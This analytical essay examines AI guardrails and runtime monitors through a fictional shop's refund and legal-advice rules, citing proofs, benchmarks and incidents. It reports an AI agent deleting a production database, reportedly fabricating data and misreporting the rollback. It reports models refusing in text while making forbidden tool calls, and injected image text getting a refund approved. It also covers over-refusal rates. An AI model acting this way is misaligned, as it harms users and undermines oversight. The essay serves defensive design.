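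For any program, one can write a script that does nothing but run that program and then issue a refund. The script issues the refund only if the program stops. A guard that judged every such script correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

The guard could instead run each script in a safe copy of the shop's systems. It would eventually catch every script that issues a refund, but it could never clear a script that had not done so yet, because the refund might come an hour later. A time limit makes the requirement decidable. The guard can check that a script issues no refund in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. If the shop's software also stops every script at that point, this narrower rule is all the shop needs.

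### How much of this applies to R3

Amer and colleagues conclude that no output filter can exactly enforce a rule against outputting X when X depends on meaning or effect. This conclusion is broader than what they prove. For example, they show that no guard can pick out every false statement of ordinary arithmetic, but they also point out that the truth of statements about addition alone is decidable.

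The case closest to R3 in Amer and colleagues' paper is a message that leads its recipient to do something harmful. They prove that a policy against such messages is undecidable when the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The shop's customers can't do this, and Amer and colleagues say that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

Real models also have a maximum output length, so they are not full generators. If the shop's replies had at most 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, there would be roughly 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. Because this number is finite, a table with the correct verdict for each reply would be an exact guard. Nobody could write that table, but it exists in principle, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exact filter for R3.

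R3 is hard to meet for more ordinary reasons. Its definition is vague, and the judge has to handle wordings that nobody anticipated. The developers should therefore expect errors whether or not some precise version of R3 is undecidable.

### Watching actions instead of judging text

A guard checks a text before anyone uses it, while a monitor such as FORGE checks each action before it takes effect. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable.

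This condition is much easier to meet. No guard can tell from the text of every script whether it will issue a refund, but a monitor doesn't need to, because it can stop a script when it tries to issue one. It prevents every refund without interfering with scripts that would not have issued one. This works only if the shop lists the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action.

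For the same reason, it is better to check the amount in the assistant's refund request than to interpret the email that led to it. R2 can therefore remain an absolute rule, as long as every refund passes through the refund service. If an old administration page could also issue refunds, R2 would no longer be guaranteed.

A monitor doesn't help with R3, because the forbidden action is sending a particular kind of text. The monitor would have to judge the text before it went out, so it would have the same problem as a guard.

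Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes a similar distinction for an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only a running total and a trustworthy clock. A rule to send nothing after the user withdraws access needs only a record of the withdrawal. Software can enforce both exactly. But a rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients needs somebody or something to recognise personal data, and that judge can make mistakes.

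Ray also describes the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, which no check before the payment can enforce. The check runs before anyone can tell whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't take the money back if none does. The shop can avoid this problem by having the refund service pay only after the confirmation email has gone out.

Some harm comes from several actions together, as with the three refunds of 80 euros. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent through a series of tool calls that each look ordinary. A monitor can catch such a series if it keeps a record of earlier actions, but according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current monitors for agents give guarantees over only one or a few steps.

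Some evidence suggests that checks on actions help in practice. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four such checks in simulated airline customer service. Each check was ordinary code that compared a proposed change with the airline's database. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, completed 29.6% of tasks without the checks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. With the checks, it completed 42.0% of tasks, and a larger repeat found almost the same improvement. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

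The checks varied widely in accuracy. All 161 of one check's blocks were correct, compared with only 5% of another's. Both were deterministic, so determinism alone doesn't make a check accurate. Reddy and colleagues also designed their software to let an action through if a check crashed. This avoids false blocks, but the guarantee is lost whenever a bug crashes the check. For refunds, the shop should instead block the action when a check crashes.

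### Vassilev's argument about prompts

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a peer-reviewed magazine, and NIST presented it in June as a mathematical proof.

Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. He assumes that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless opening. He treats the guardrails as a checker, which accepts a true statement only if it receives a proof that it can verify. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974:

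1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but infinitely many forbidden prompts. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program has to contain the number n, but that takes little space (a million takes only 20 bits), so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
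4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, even where the statement is true.

Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited context window, since real windows are far too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

The argument shows that the checker can't verify certain truths about the length of programs, but a guardrail needs to establish whether a prompt is forbidden. Vassilev concludes from the unverifiable truths that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which the proof doesn't seem to justify. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" is a counterexample. It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies to it, yet a simple filter catches all of them. The search in step 3 also requires a way to recognise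 forbidden prompts, which the guardrail was supposed to lack.

His practical conclusion is still plausible for reasons that don't depend on the proof. People can express the same intention in endless ways, and people with different intentions can use the same words. In one of his examples, a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

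Unlike Theorem 1, his claim concerns prompts rather than outputs, and missed attacks rather than both kinds of error. It is also meant to cover every policy, while Theorem 1 separates the policies that allow an exact guard from those that don't. Amer and colleagues' paper is a first preprint, so it has less formal standing than Vassilev's article. But its central proof is short, easy to check and based on long-established mathematics, and the paper supports its conclusion better than Vassilev's article does.

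### What the proofs leave open

Both arguments are about the worst case. They don't establish an error rate or show that guardrails are useless, because a guard's infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that nobody will ever send.

Amer and colleagues make this point with a construction that works for any policy and any fixed pattern of use. Their guard passes only the texts on a list of permitted texts and blocks everything else. The guard is sound, and a long enough list can make its false blocks as rare as one likes. The shop could do something similar by having a lawyer approve a set of standard replies and letting the assistant send only those. If the approved replies covered 90% of the permitted answers customers need, staff would have to write the other 10%. The shop would then have an exact rule for which texts the assistant can send, but would still depend on the lawyer's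 judgement of each one.

A low average error can conceal a serious weakness, because attackers don't write typical emails. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose one email in 1,000 comes from someone who wants a written legal opinion to use against the shop, half of those emails succeed, and each success costs the shop at least 400 euros. Even if the judge is almost always right about ordinary customers, the expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × 400 = 0.20 euros per email, or 2,000 euros a month on 10,000 emails.

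The shop also has to choose between the two kinds of error. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for any given rate of missed violations, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. No combination of filters can do better using the same information. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month, of which 100 contain legal advice. The developers compare two settings of the judge:

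| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice sent to customers | 8 replies | 2 replies |
| Legal advice held for staff | 92 replies | 98 replies |
| Permitted replies held by mistake | 99 (1%) | 792 (8%) |
| Staff time at three minutes per held reply | About 9.5 hours | 44.5 hours |

The strict setting prevents six more violations a month and requires 35 more hours of work. Giving the judge more information might improve both figures. For instance, if it has been reading only the draft reply, the developers could also give it the customer's email. Ray adds that error rates measured on old recordings may not hold once the guard is running, because a model may try something different after a refusal.

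### Stating the errors a requirement tolerates

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy of this kind state which errors it tolerates and how often, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. This is a recommendation about good practice, not a consequence of their theorem, so it suits R3 even though R3 may not be undecidable. The shop might rewrite "the assistant gives no legal advice" as follows:

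| Part | R3 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | A reply that applies the law to the customer's situation, recommends a legal step or predicts its result. Repeating the shop's published terms is permitted. |
| Tolerated missed violations | At most 1 in 1,000 replies sent |
| Tolerated false blocks | At most 2% of permitted replies |
| Use | Emails from customers in English, in the shop's usual mix of subjects |
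| Adversary | A customer who words a request in up to ten ways and has not seen the judge's instructions. At most 1 in 20 such customers obtains legal advice. |
| Review | Staff check held replies within one working day. A lawyer reviews complaints and a monthly sample of sent replies, and can stop the assistant from sending replies automatically. |
| Residual risk | The head of customer service accepts the tolerated errors, and the risk from attackers who make more attempts or know the judge's instructions. |

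The lenient setting would meet both limits for ordinary use, while the strict setting would exceed the limit on false blocks. Without that limit, the developers could satisfy R3 by holding every reply, which would make customers with ordinary questions wait.

The numbers are business decisions, and they are only targets until somebody tests the judge. R2 should not have a tolerated error rate, because the refund service can enforce that requirement exactly. If the shop allowed one large refund in 1,000 to go out without approval, it would be accepting a risk that it could easily remove.

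Reviewers also need enough information, time and authority to question a system and change it, as Amer and colleagues argue. For R3, the lawyer needs to see the customer's email and the judge's verdict along with the reply. She must also be able to stop automatic replies without first persuading the team that built the assistant.

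## Where deployed guardrails fall short of the written requirement

The shop's refund service can enforce R2 exactly, but only if the developers build the check, route every refund through it and switch it on. Many requirements go unmet because a team missed a step like these, regardless of what filters can do in principle. Six causes recur, and each leaves a sign that a reviewer can find in the settings, the diagram or the logs, often without knowing how the model works.

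### Rules that exist only in the prompt

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a written directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

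Accounts differ on whether the deleted data was recoverable. The OECD incident record *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent and says the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. However, the record's summary is AI-generated, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand after the agent told him a rollback would not work.

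The agent had enough access to delete the production database, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. That access explains the deletion better than the agent's later statement that it had "panicked". Baracaldo blames the deletion on "Pretty Please" enforcement.

Most of Replit's fixes limited what the agent could access. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without giving it access to the live code. Customers can use that setting instead of instructing the agent to show changes before making them.

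Instructions have some effect, which Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and had a simulated user press for data that the model's role did not allow. In some runs they added a safety paragraph to the system prompt, telling the model to verify that each action was authorised and not to touch sensitive personal data without explicit permission. In others they added a paragraph encouraging the model to use its tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

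| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the safety paragraph | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The safety paragraph helped every model, but all of them still broke the rule in some runs, from 5% to 62% depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead on the ordinary prompt came mostly from using no tools in 74% of runs. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, since it made fewer tool calls of every kind when the prompt encouraged them. Newer models may do better, but the spread shows how much a prompt rule's strength depends on the model and the surrounding text. A developer at the shop who adds "always look up the order before you reply" could weaken a rule elsewhere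 in the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira did not test the two paragraphs together, so the size of that effect is unknown.

A reviewer can find rules that exist only in the prompt by testing the shop's systems without the model. In a test copy of those systems, a developer signs in with the assistant's credentials and manually requests a refund of 140 euros. If the money goes out without approval, the systems don't enforce R2.

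### Filters that enforce their supplier's categories

Suppliers train many filters on a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech. If a company's rule is not on the list, the filter can work as the supplier intended and still let every violation through. The gap is harder to notice when a category partly matches the rule. Suppose the shop's supplier offers a "specialist advice" category meant for dangerous medical tips, and never trained the filter on predictions about court cases. The developers might still mark R3 as covered because of the category's name.

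*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compared guards with fixed categories to guards that read a written policy along with each text. It used several benchmarks, including HarmBench, which contains requests that are harmful by general standards, and PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a guard can tell if a web agent's recorded actions broke a specific rule. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, the same measure as in the PolicyGuard test.

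| Guard | Basis for its verdict | HarmBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | Fixed categories | 68.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed categories | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Fixed categories, with written reasoning | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | A general model with the policy in its prompt | 83.2 | 53.5 |
| DynaGuard-4B | The written policy | 86.3 | 77.0 |
| LPG-4B | The written policy | 96.4 | 77.9 |
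| GPT-4o | A general model with the policy in its prompt | 82.3 | 87.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that guards with fixed categories degrade sharply when the policy changes, and ShieldGemma's result supports this. The other results in the table fit less well. GuardReasoner did about as well on specific rules as the two models specialised for reading policies, and Qwen3-4B did worse than Llama Guard even though it was given the policy. Access to the rule seems to help mainly when the model is good enough to apply it. GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, had the best score on specific rules.

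Some guards make little use of the policy they are given. Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and ran the guards again. The remaining rules permitted the text, so the correct verdict was "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a larger version of the guard in the table, switched to that verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Changing only the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Its special training appears to have taught it what violations usually look like, but made it somewhat less responsive to the particular rules a customer supplies.

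LPG, the researchers' own guard, lists the numbers of the rules that a text has broken. Before giving its verdict, it works through the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten internal steps without writing them out, which makes it about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that reasons in text. The researchers tested it on a difficult benchmark with about 14 rules per example, some reordered or deleted. LPG's verdict was right 72.2% of the time, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%, even though LPG had trained on examples of the same kind. A shop with five rules gives a guard an easier task, but pasting R3 into the guard's settings does not guarantee that the guard will enforce it.

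A case in Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), a consultancy's account of applications it has tested, may have the same cause. The client's app combined a person's insurance cover with public health information to produce a personal brochure. The company wanted the app to stay within set limits of health guidance, but at first it went beyond them despite its guardrails. Kroll attributes this to a mismatch between the guardrails and the company's goals. A filter for general harms would let such advice through, because advice outside an app's remit can be harmless. Kroll's testers also found that they could get malicious code into the brochure, which might have let an attacker steal health data. The account does not name the client, describe the guardrails or explain how the client closed either gap, so outsiders cannot check the cause.

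This problem is usually visible in the filter's log. If the logged reasons are labels such as "violence" or "harassment" and nobody at the shop can say which numbered requirement each belongs to, the filter is enforcing its supplier's list. The reverse check is to look for requirements that have never appeared as a reason.

### Paths that no guardrail inspects

A filter may apply the right rule to only some of the text that reaches or leaves the model. Baracaldo surveyed 19 kinds of policy, and her table shows where each one applies. Ten cover a single exchange of question and answer, but only three cover a conversation of several turns, and only one covers the agent's memory. Detectors of harmful content and of false statements cover only single exchanges. The table classifies published approaches, not how companies have set up their own systems, but a team that assembles its guardrails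 from such products will probably have the same gaps.

The shop's abuse filter reads customers' emails, but a gift message reaches the model through the order database and never passes the filter. Similarly, a judge that reads one reply at a time can miss legal advice. If a customer asks whether the manufacturer would lose in court and how much she would get, the assistant might answer, "Yes, and probably about 200 euros." That reply isn't recognisable as legal advice without her question.

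A guardrail's reliability can also depend on language. The detailed wording of R3 sets error rates for emails in English. A customer who writes in Dutch will probably get an answer in Dutch, and nobody at the shop knows whether the judge recognises legal advice in Dutch.

Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search their emails, can label an email as confidential and set up a data loss prevention policy, a rule meant to stop Copilot from using labelled material. Early in 2026, Copilot Chat still summarised labelled emails from the Sent and Drafts folders of some customers who had done both. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, although sent messages presumably quoted many incoming ones. The cause was an error in Microsoft's code. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes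 Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that customers began to complain on 21 January and that Microsoft started to roll out a fix in early February.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how easily a customer could miss such an error. The author's own organisation was affected, but the author learned of the problem only from a reader's comment, after the fix had arrived. The author then asked Copilot Chat about a labelled email on a fictitious project, and it replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. In January, the same test on an email in the inbox would probably have passed too, but it would not have shown how Copilot Chat handled labelled emails in other folders.

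The rule that failed was strict and had hard enforcement, the best combination on Baracaldo's axes. Deterministic software reliably applies a rule only where its programmers connected it.

Kroll describes an online pharmacy's assistant that answered questions about medicines from a database of drug fact sheets and cited the sheets it used. The pharmacy needed the answers to be accurate, but its filter checked only the questions and blocked any that looked like an attack. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information. Comparing each answer with the cited sheet would have given the pharmacy a second chance to catch the error, but Kroll mentions no such check and doesn't report what the pharmacy changed.

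The shop's developers can find uninspected paths by writing, beside each row in their table of flows, which guardrail inspects that flow. They can then check the table against the logs. If customers sent 10,000 emails and 3,000 attachments last month, and the filter recorded 10,000 checks, it probably never received the attachments.

### Checks on text when the harm is an action

A model can write a proper refusal after it has already taken the forbidden action. Teams can miss this because they often judge a model by its replies, which are easy to read and collect. Cartagena and Teixeira designed their study mainly to measure this mismatch. They used fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was forbidden, and a separate pattern match to determine whether the model's final answer was a refusal. They counted a case when the model attempted a forbidden call but its final answer refused and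 contained none of the personal data they had planted.

With the safety paragraph in the prompt, models refused a request but still made the tool calls 219 times, in about 5% of the runs that tried to obtain forbidden data. All six models did this. Almost half the cases came from the legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably triggered refusals but the tool calls still went ahead.

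A team that treats refusals as evidence of safety needs to know what share of them came with a forbidden call. When the prompt included the safety paragraph, that share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%).

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the action as simultaneous, but they scored the answer that the model gave after its tool calls had finished. Their numbers may therefore include cases where a model opened a file, found personal data in it and then properly declined to pass the data on. Such a refusal still prevents part of the harm when the tool only reads records, but it comes too late when the tool pays money or sends a document.

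Plain leaks were more common than mismatches for almost every model. On the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of runs. In 46% of runs, its answer also contained planted personal data, which a filter that recognised such data could have caught. In the other 23% of runs, about a third of those with a forbidden call, the answer would have looked clean to the filter.

The researchers repeated the scenarios with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the study was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Leaks on the ordinary prompt fell for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. Because the guardrail had no visible effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, the company should expect those attempts to succeed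 at the old rate if the guardrail stops working. Cartagena's own open-source library did both the blocking and the scoring, so a replication with other software would be useful.

In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it and that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to use its tools anyway and let the access controls determine what was permitted. It tried to read four production passwords and keys, and the access controls blocked the calls. A company that relied on the model's judgement to enforce permissions would have had nothing to stop those calls, even though the model recognised the attack.

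At the shop, the corresponding failure is a reply that declines a refund the assistant has already requested. Staff can look for it by checking conversations in which the assistant refused a refund against the refund service's log for those conversations. A test report that contains only chat transcripts is also a warning sign, because nobody could detect this failure by reading it.

### Checks on single steps when the violation depends on earlier ones

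Whether an action is permitted can depend on what happened before it, so a guardrail that receives only the action cannot distinguish a violation from an acceptable action. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but earlier steps make it a violation in only one of them.

One of their examples could come from the shop. A customer asks for a copy of an order notification. The agent finds the order, takes a delivery address from the case it is working on, attaches the notification and sends it. This is acceptable if the address is the verified contact on the order, but if it belongs to someone else, the agent has disclosed a customer's details. The final action is "send notification" in both cases. In other pairs, the unacceptable version involves a missing approval, harmless facts that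 become sensitive in combination, or a task that has drifted away from the user's request.

Cong and colleagues gave one evaluator only the final action and the policy, and it detected 9% of the violations. A second evaluator also received the earlier steps and records such as approvals and data labels, and had to work out the current state before giving a verdict. It detected 96% of the violations and correctly accepted 94% of their harmless counterparts, so its higher detection rate did not come from simply flagging everything.

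The 9% is partly a result of the design, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a pair only if nobody could see the violation in the action itself, which almost guaranteed a low score. Their comparison of guardrails is more informative because it also includes violations that are visible in the action. The table shows the share of violations that each guardrail left in place.

| Guardrail | Violations visible in a single step | Violations that depend on earlier state |
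|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 50% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67% | 100% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 100% |
| Rules that read the earlier steps | 17% | 92% |
| A model as judge of the current action | 10% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, a model that reasons about the whole sequence | 8% | 39% |

Rules for each step look excellent in the table's first column but catch nothing in the second. Giving the rules access to earlier steps barely helped, because a list of previous actions doesn't state that an address is unverified or that an approval is missing. Something has to derive those facts. The second evaluator, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, also produced the figures in the table. It agreed closely with human annotators, though Cong and colleagues can't rule out that language models share some biases.

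The paper also reports a four-week audit of a working marketing agent at an online retailer. The agent did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks, with 8% of its workflows ending in a violation. But the audit by state gave a residual risk of 0.61, which the paper defines as a share of the risky workflows, not of all its workflows. Many of these violations had not yet done any harm. For example, a campaign draft might have included internal prices but not yet left the company. The audit worked from records and blocked nothing, so it doesn't show how such a check would perform in live use.

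Each audited action cost about 0.28 US cents and typically took 0.43 seconds, so checking 10,000 actions a month would cost the shop about 28 dollars. For the notification, the shop can do better with ordinary code that compares the recipient with the verified contact on the order. A model is worth its cost when no record contains the relevant fact, such as whether a draft includes pricing information.

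The wording of a requirement often shows that it depends on earlier state. Words such as "after", "unless", "already", "approved" and "in total" refer to something outside the current action. The reviewer then looks at what the guardrail receives. If a requirement limits refunds "in total" and the guardrail's check receives only the amount of one refund, even a well-written check can't enforce the limit.

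### Safeguards that never went into operation

Sometimes everyone agrees that a safeguard is a good idea, but nobody puts it in place. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. All had used language models, and the researchers asked each to design a workflow, criticise it and suggest protections.

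Nearly all the participants mentioned supplying the model with retrieved documents so that it would invent less, but only one did this in practice. Participants also proposed fine-tuning a model on their own data, but none had done so, and they conceded that they lacked the data, the resources or the expertise. Almost all said that running a model on their own hardware would easily prevent data leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their security work.

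The participants recommended these safeguards, but the study does not report that their employers had formally adopted them. It is therefore evidence of a gap between advice and practice, which is weaker than evidence of broken commitments. The interviews also rely on what people chose to disclose, and most participants came from Western Europe. Still, ignorance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the participants were security specialists. Many described commercial pressure to adopt language models quickly, which makes it easy to postpone a safeguard that needs months of preparation.

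People can also gradually stop following a safeguard. One manager warned that people skip a review because the model has been right so far, and keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Another manager reported that employees bypassed the organisation's safeguards entirely by forwarding data to private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

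Enforcement of R2 could weaken in the same way, and this would be visible in the approval times in the log. If a careful check takes three minutes and the typical approval takes four seconds, reviewers are usually approving the claim without checking it carefully.

Developers often run a new guardrail in a mode that records violations without blocking them, so that they can count its mistakes before it affects customers. Cartagena and Teixeira included such a mode in their study, and the models behaved no differently than they did without monitoring. If the shop's developers planned to switch to blocking after two weeks but forgot, the dashboard would still show detected violations and look reassuring, although nothing was being blocked.

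Koch suggests asking whether an outsider could later determine which policy applied and whether the declared guardrail ran. For the shop, a reviewer could ask for the most recent action each guardrail stopped, with its date. A guardrail that has stopped nothing in six months may have had nothing to stop, so the developers should test it with a deliberate violation.

### When several causes combine

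Kroll tested a retailer's refund app that closely resembles the shop's assistant. Customers uploaded a picture of their receipt, and the app used AI to read it and check that the retailer had a record of the purchase. If everything matched, the app paid the refund automatically. Anything unusual was supposed to go to a person for review. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the app approved the refund at once. Kroll warns that the flaw could have cost the business a significant amount, but does not say how the retailer fixed it.

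The review step may have worked, but the suspicious claim never reached it. A stranger could get text into the model through the image, and no guardrail appears to have stopped that text. The same model, having just read the image, also seems to have decided whether to send the claim for review. Filtering text in images would address the first weakness but not the second, so another misleading input could still lead the model to skip the review.

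A more reliable fix would use ordinary code instead of the model to make the decision. The code could compare the order number, amount and card with the purchase record and send every mismatch to staff, regardless of what the picture contained.

The shop has the same path because one of its help pages tells the assistant to ask for a photograph of the damage. Someone could use a misleading picture to get refunds too small for R2 to catch, up to the daily limit on automatic payments.

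## What guardrails do that no requirement describes

Guardrail behaviour that no requirement describes is harder to find than an unmet requirement, because there is no written rule to compare it with. A rented filter comes with categories, thresholds, time limits and logging already set. Once the shop's developers switch it on, those settings affect which customers get an answer, what the answer contains and who keeps a copy. Nobody at the shop chose or tests the settings, so the first sign of a bad one is often a complaint.

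### Protection against usefulness in 2025

Kumar and colleagues measured how much guardrails reduce usefulness. They tested five open-source guardrails, five commercial services and four general models used as judges. They ran each judge with three prompts: a simple one that listed ten kinds of violation, a detailed one that defined them with examples, and one that also told the model to reason in four steps. They tested all 22 configurations on five sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks.

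The results are F1 scores, which are hard to interpret, so the table converts them into shares of prompts for two sets: PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests. The conversion assumes that each set contained only the kind of prompt it was meant to. If all the prompts in a set are harmless, a score of F means that the guardrail let through a share F ÷ (2 − F) of them, so a score of 0.963 means it blocked about 7%.

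| Guardrail | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught | Average time on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's content filter | 0% | 9% | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 65% | 0.20 s |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 47% | 1.54 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 7% | 64% | 0.58 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 8% | 76% | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 30% | 81% | 1.84 s |

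Extra protection blocked more harmless prompts, but how many more varied a great deal. With the detailed prompt instead of the simple one, Gemini caught 12 more attacks in every 100 and blocked about one more harmless prompt. With the reasoning steps added, it caught a further 5 attacks and blocked 22 more harmless prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in protection reduces usefulness or speed, but their figures suggest a weaker claim. The service from Enkrypt AI, which employs the researchers, scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten sets and was faster. The comparison needs checking, but a company with a poor guardrail can improve both score and speed by replacing it. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only when a guardrail already makes the best possible use of the information it has.

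False blocks were worst on a set of popular prompts, most of which ask the model to play a role, such as a travel guide. Bedrock's score of 0.112 implies that it blocked about 94% of them. Many attacks also start by giving the model a role, which may explain the false blocks.

### False blocks in 2026

In more recent measurements, the share of harmless texts that guardrails block ranges from zero to over half, largely because researchers test such different texts. On real harmless traffic, the guards presented in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of text queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%.

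Sensitive subjects raise the rate of false blocks. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 2. But OpenAI's service caught only 506 of 1,100 high-risk medical questions, while Llama Guard caught 1,085. A buyer who compared only false blocks would choose the filter that missed more than half of the high-risk questions.

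General models acting as judges can do far worse. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) describes groups of agents that debated harmless problems in mathematics, science and programming. A judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the debates, depending on the benchmark, while a dedicated guard model blocked none. On the programming problems, the judge's blocks lowered the agents' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. The shop's judge for R3 has a narrower task, but the developers can't assume that a capable model will avoid blocking harmless content.

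The model behind the filter also refuses some prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, since the user doesn't care which part of the system was responsible. The model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts with no effective filter. This rose to 26 unanswered prompts with a guard model added, and to 39 with a prompt that primed the model to refuse, although that prompt blocks nothing itself. A stern warning in the shop's system prompt could therefore cause more false refusals than the filter does.

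### Who gets blocked

An average rate can hide a severe problem for a few people. Suppose the shop's filter blocks 400 of 10,000 harmless emails, or 4%. If 100 of those emails describe injuries and the filter blocks 60 of them, the rate for injured customers is 60%. (What share of all blocked emails are harmless is a separate question, which depends on how rare abuse is.)

Guardrails can also behave differently from one language to another. A customer who posted *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* on Microsoft's help forum found harmless phrases blocked significantly more often in French than in English. That was one person's test, but a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists French among the eight languages in which the company had trained and tested its main filters. Dutch is missing from that list and from the supported languages in Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*.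 The shop's Dutch customers could face more false blocks, more missed violations or both.

Models also treat users differently depending on who they are or whom they mention. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that some refuse harmless prompts simply because the prompts mention a prominent racial or religious group. The same models often protect disabled people less well from real attacks.

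*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that stating an identity changed the probability that a model would refuse. When users wrote in a dialect without stating an identity, refusals fell in every group. Dialect also made the models worse at recognising sensitive subjects, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better service. A shop's chatbot might treat two customers with the same complaint differently because of how they write, even though nothing in the shop's policy justifies it.

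### Rules inherited from the provider

Baracaldo and colleagues point out that models and guardrails come with principles their makers chose. These principles are usually described vaguely, and customers have no control over them.

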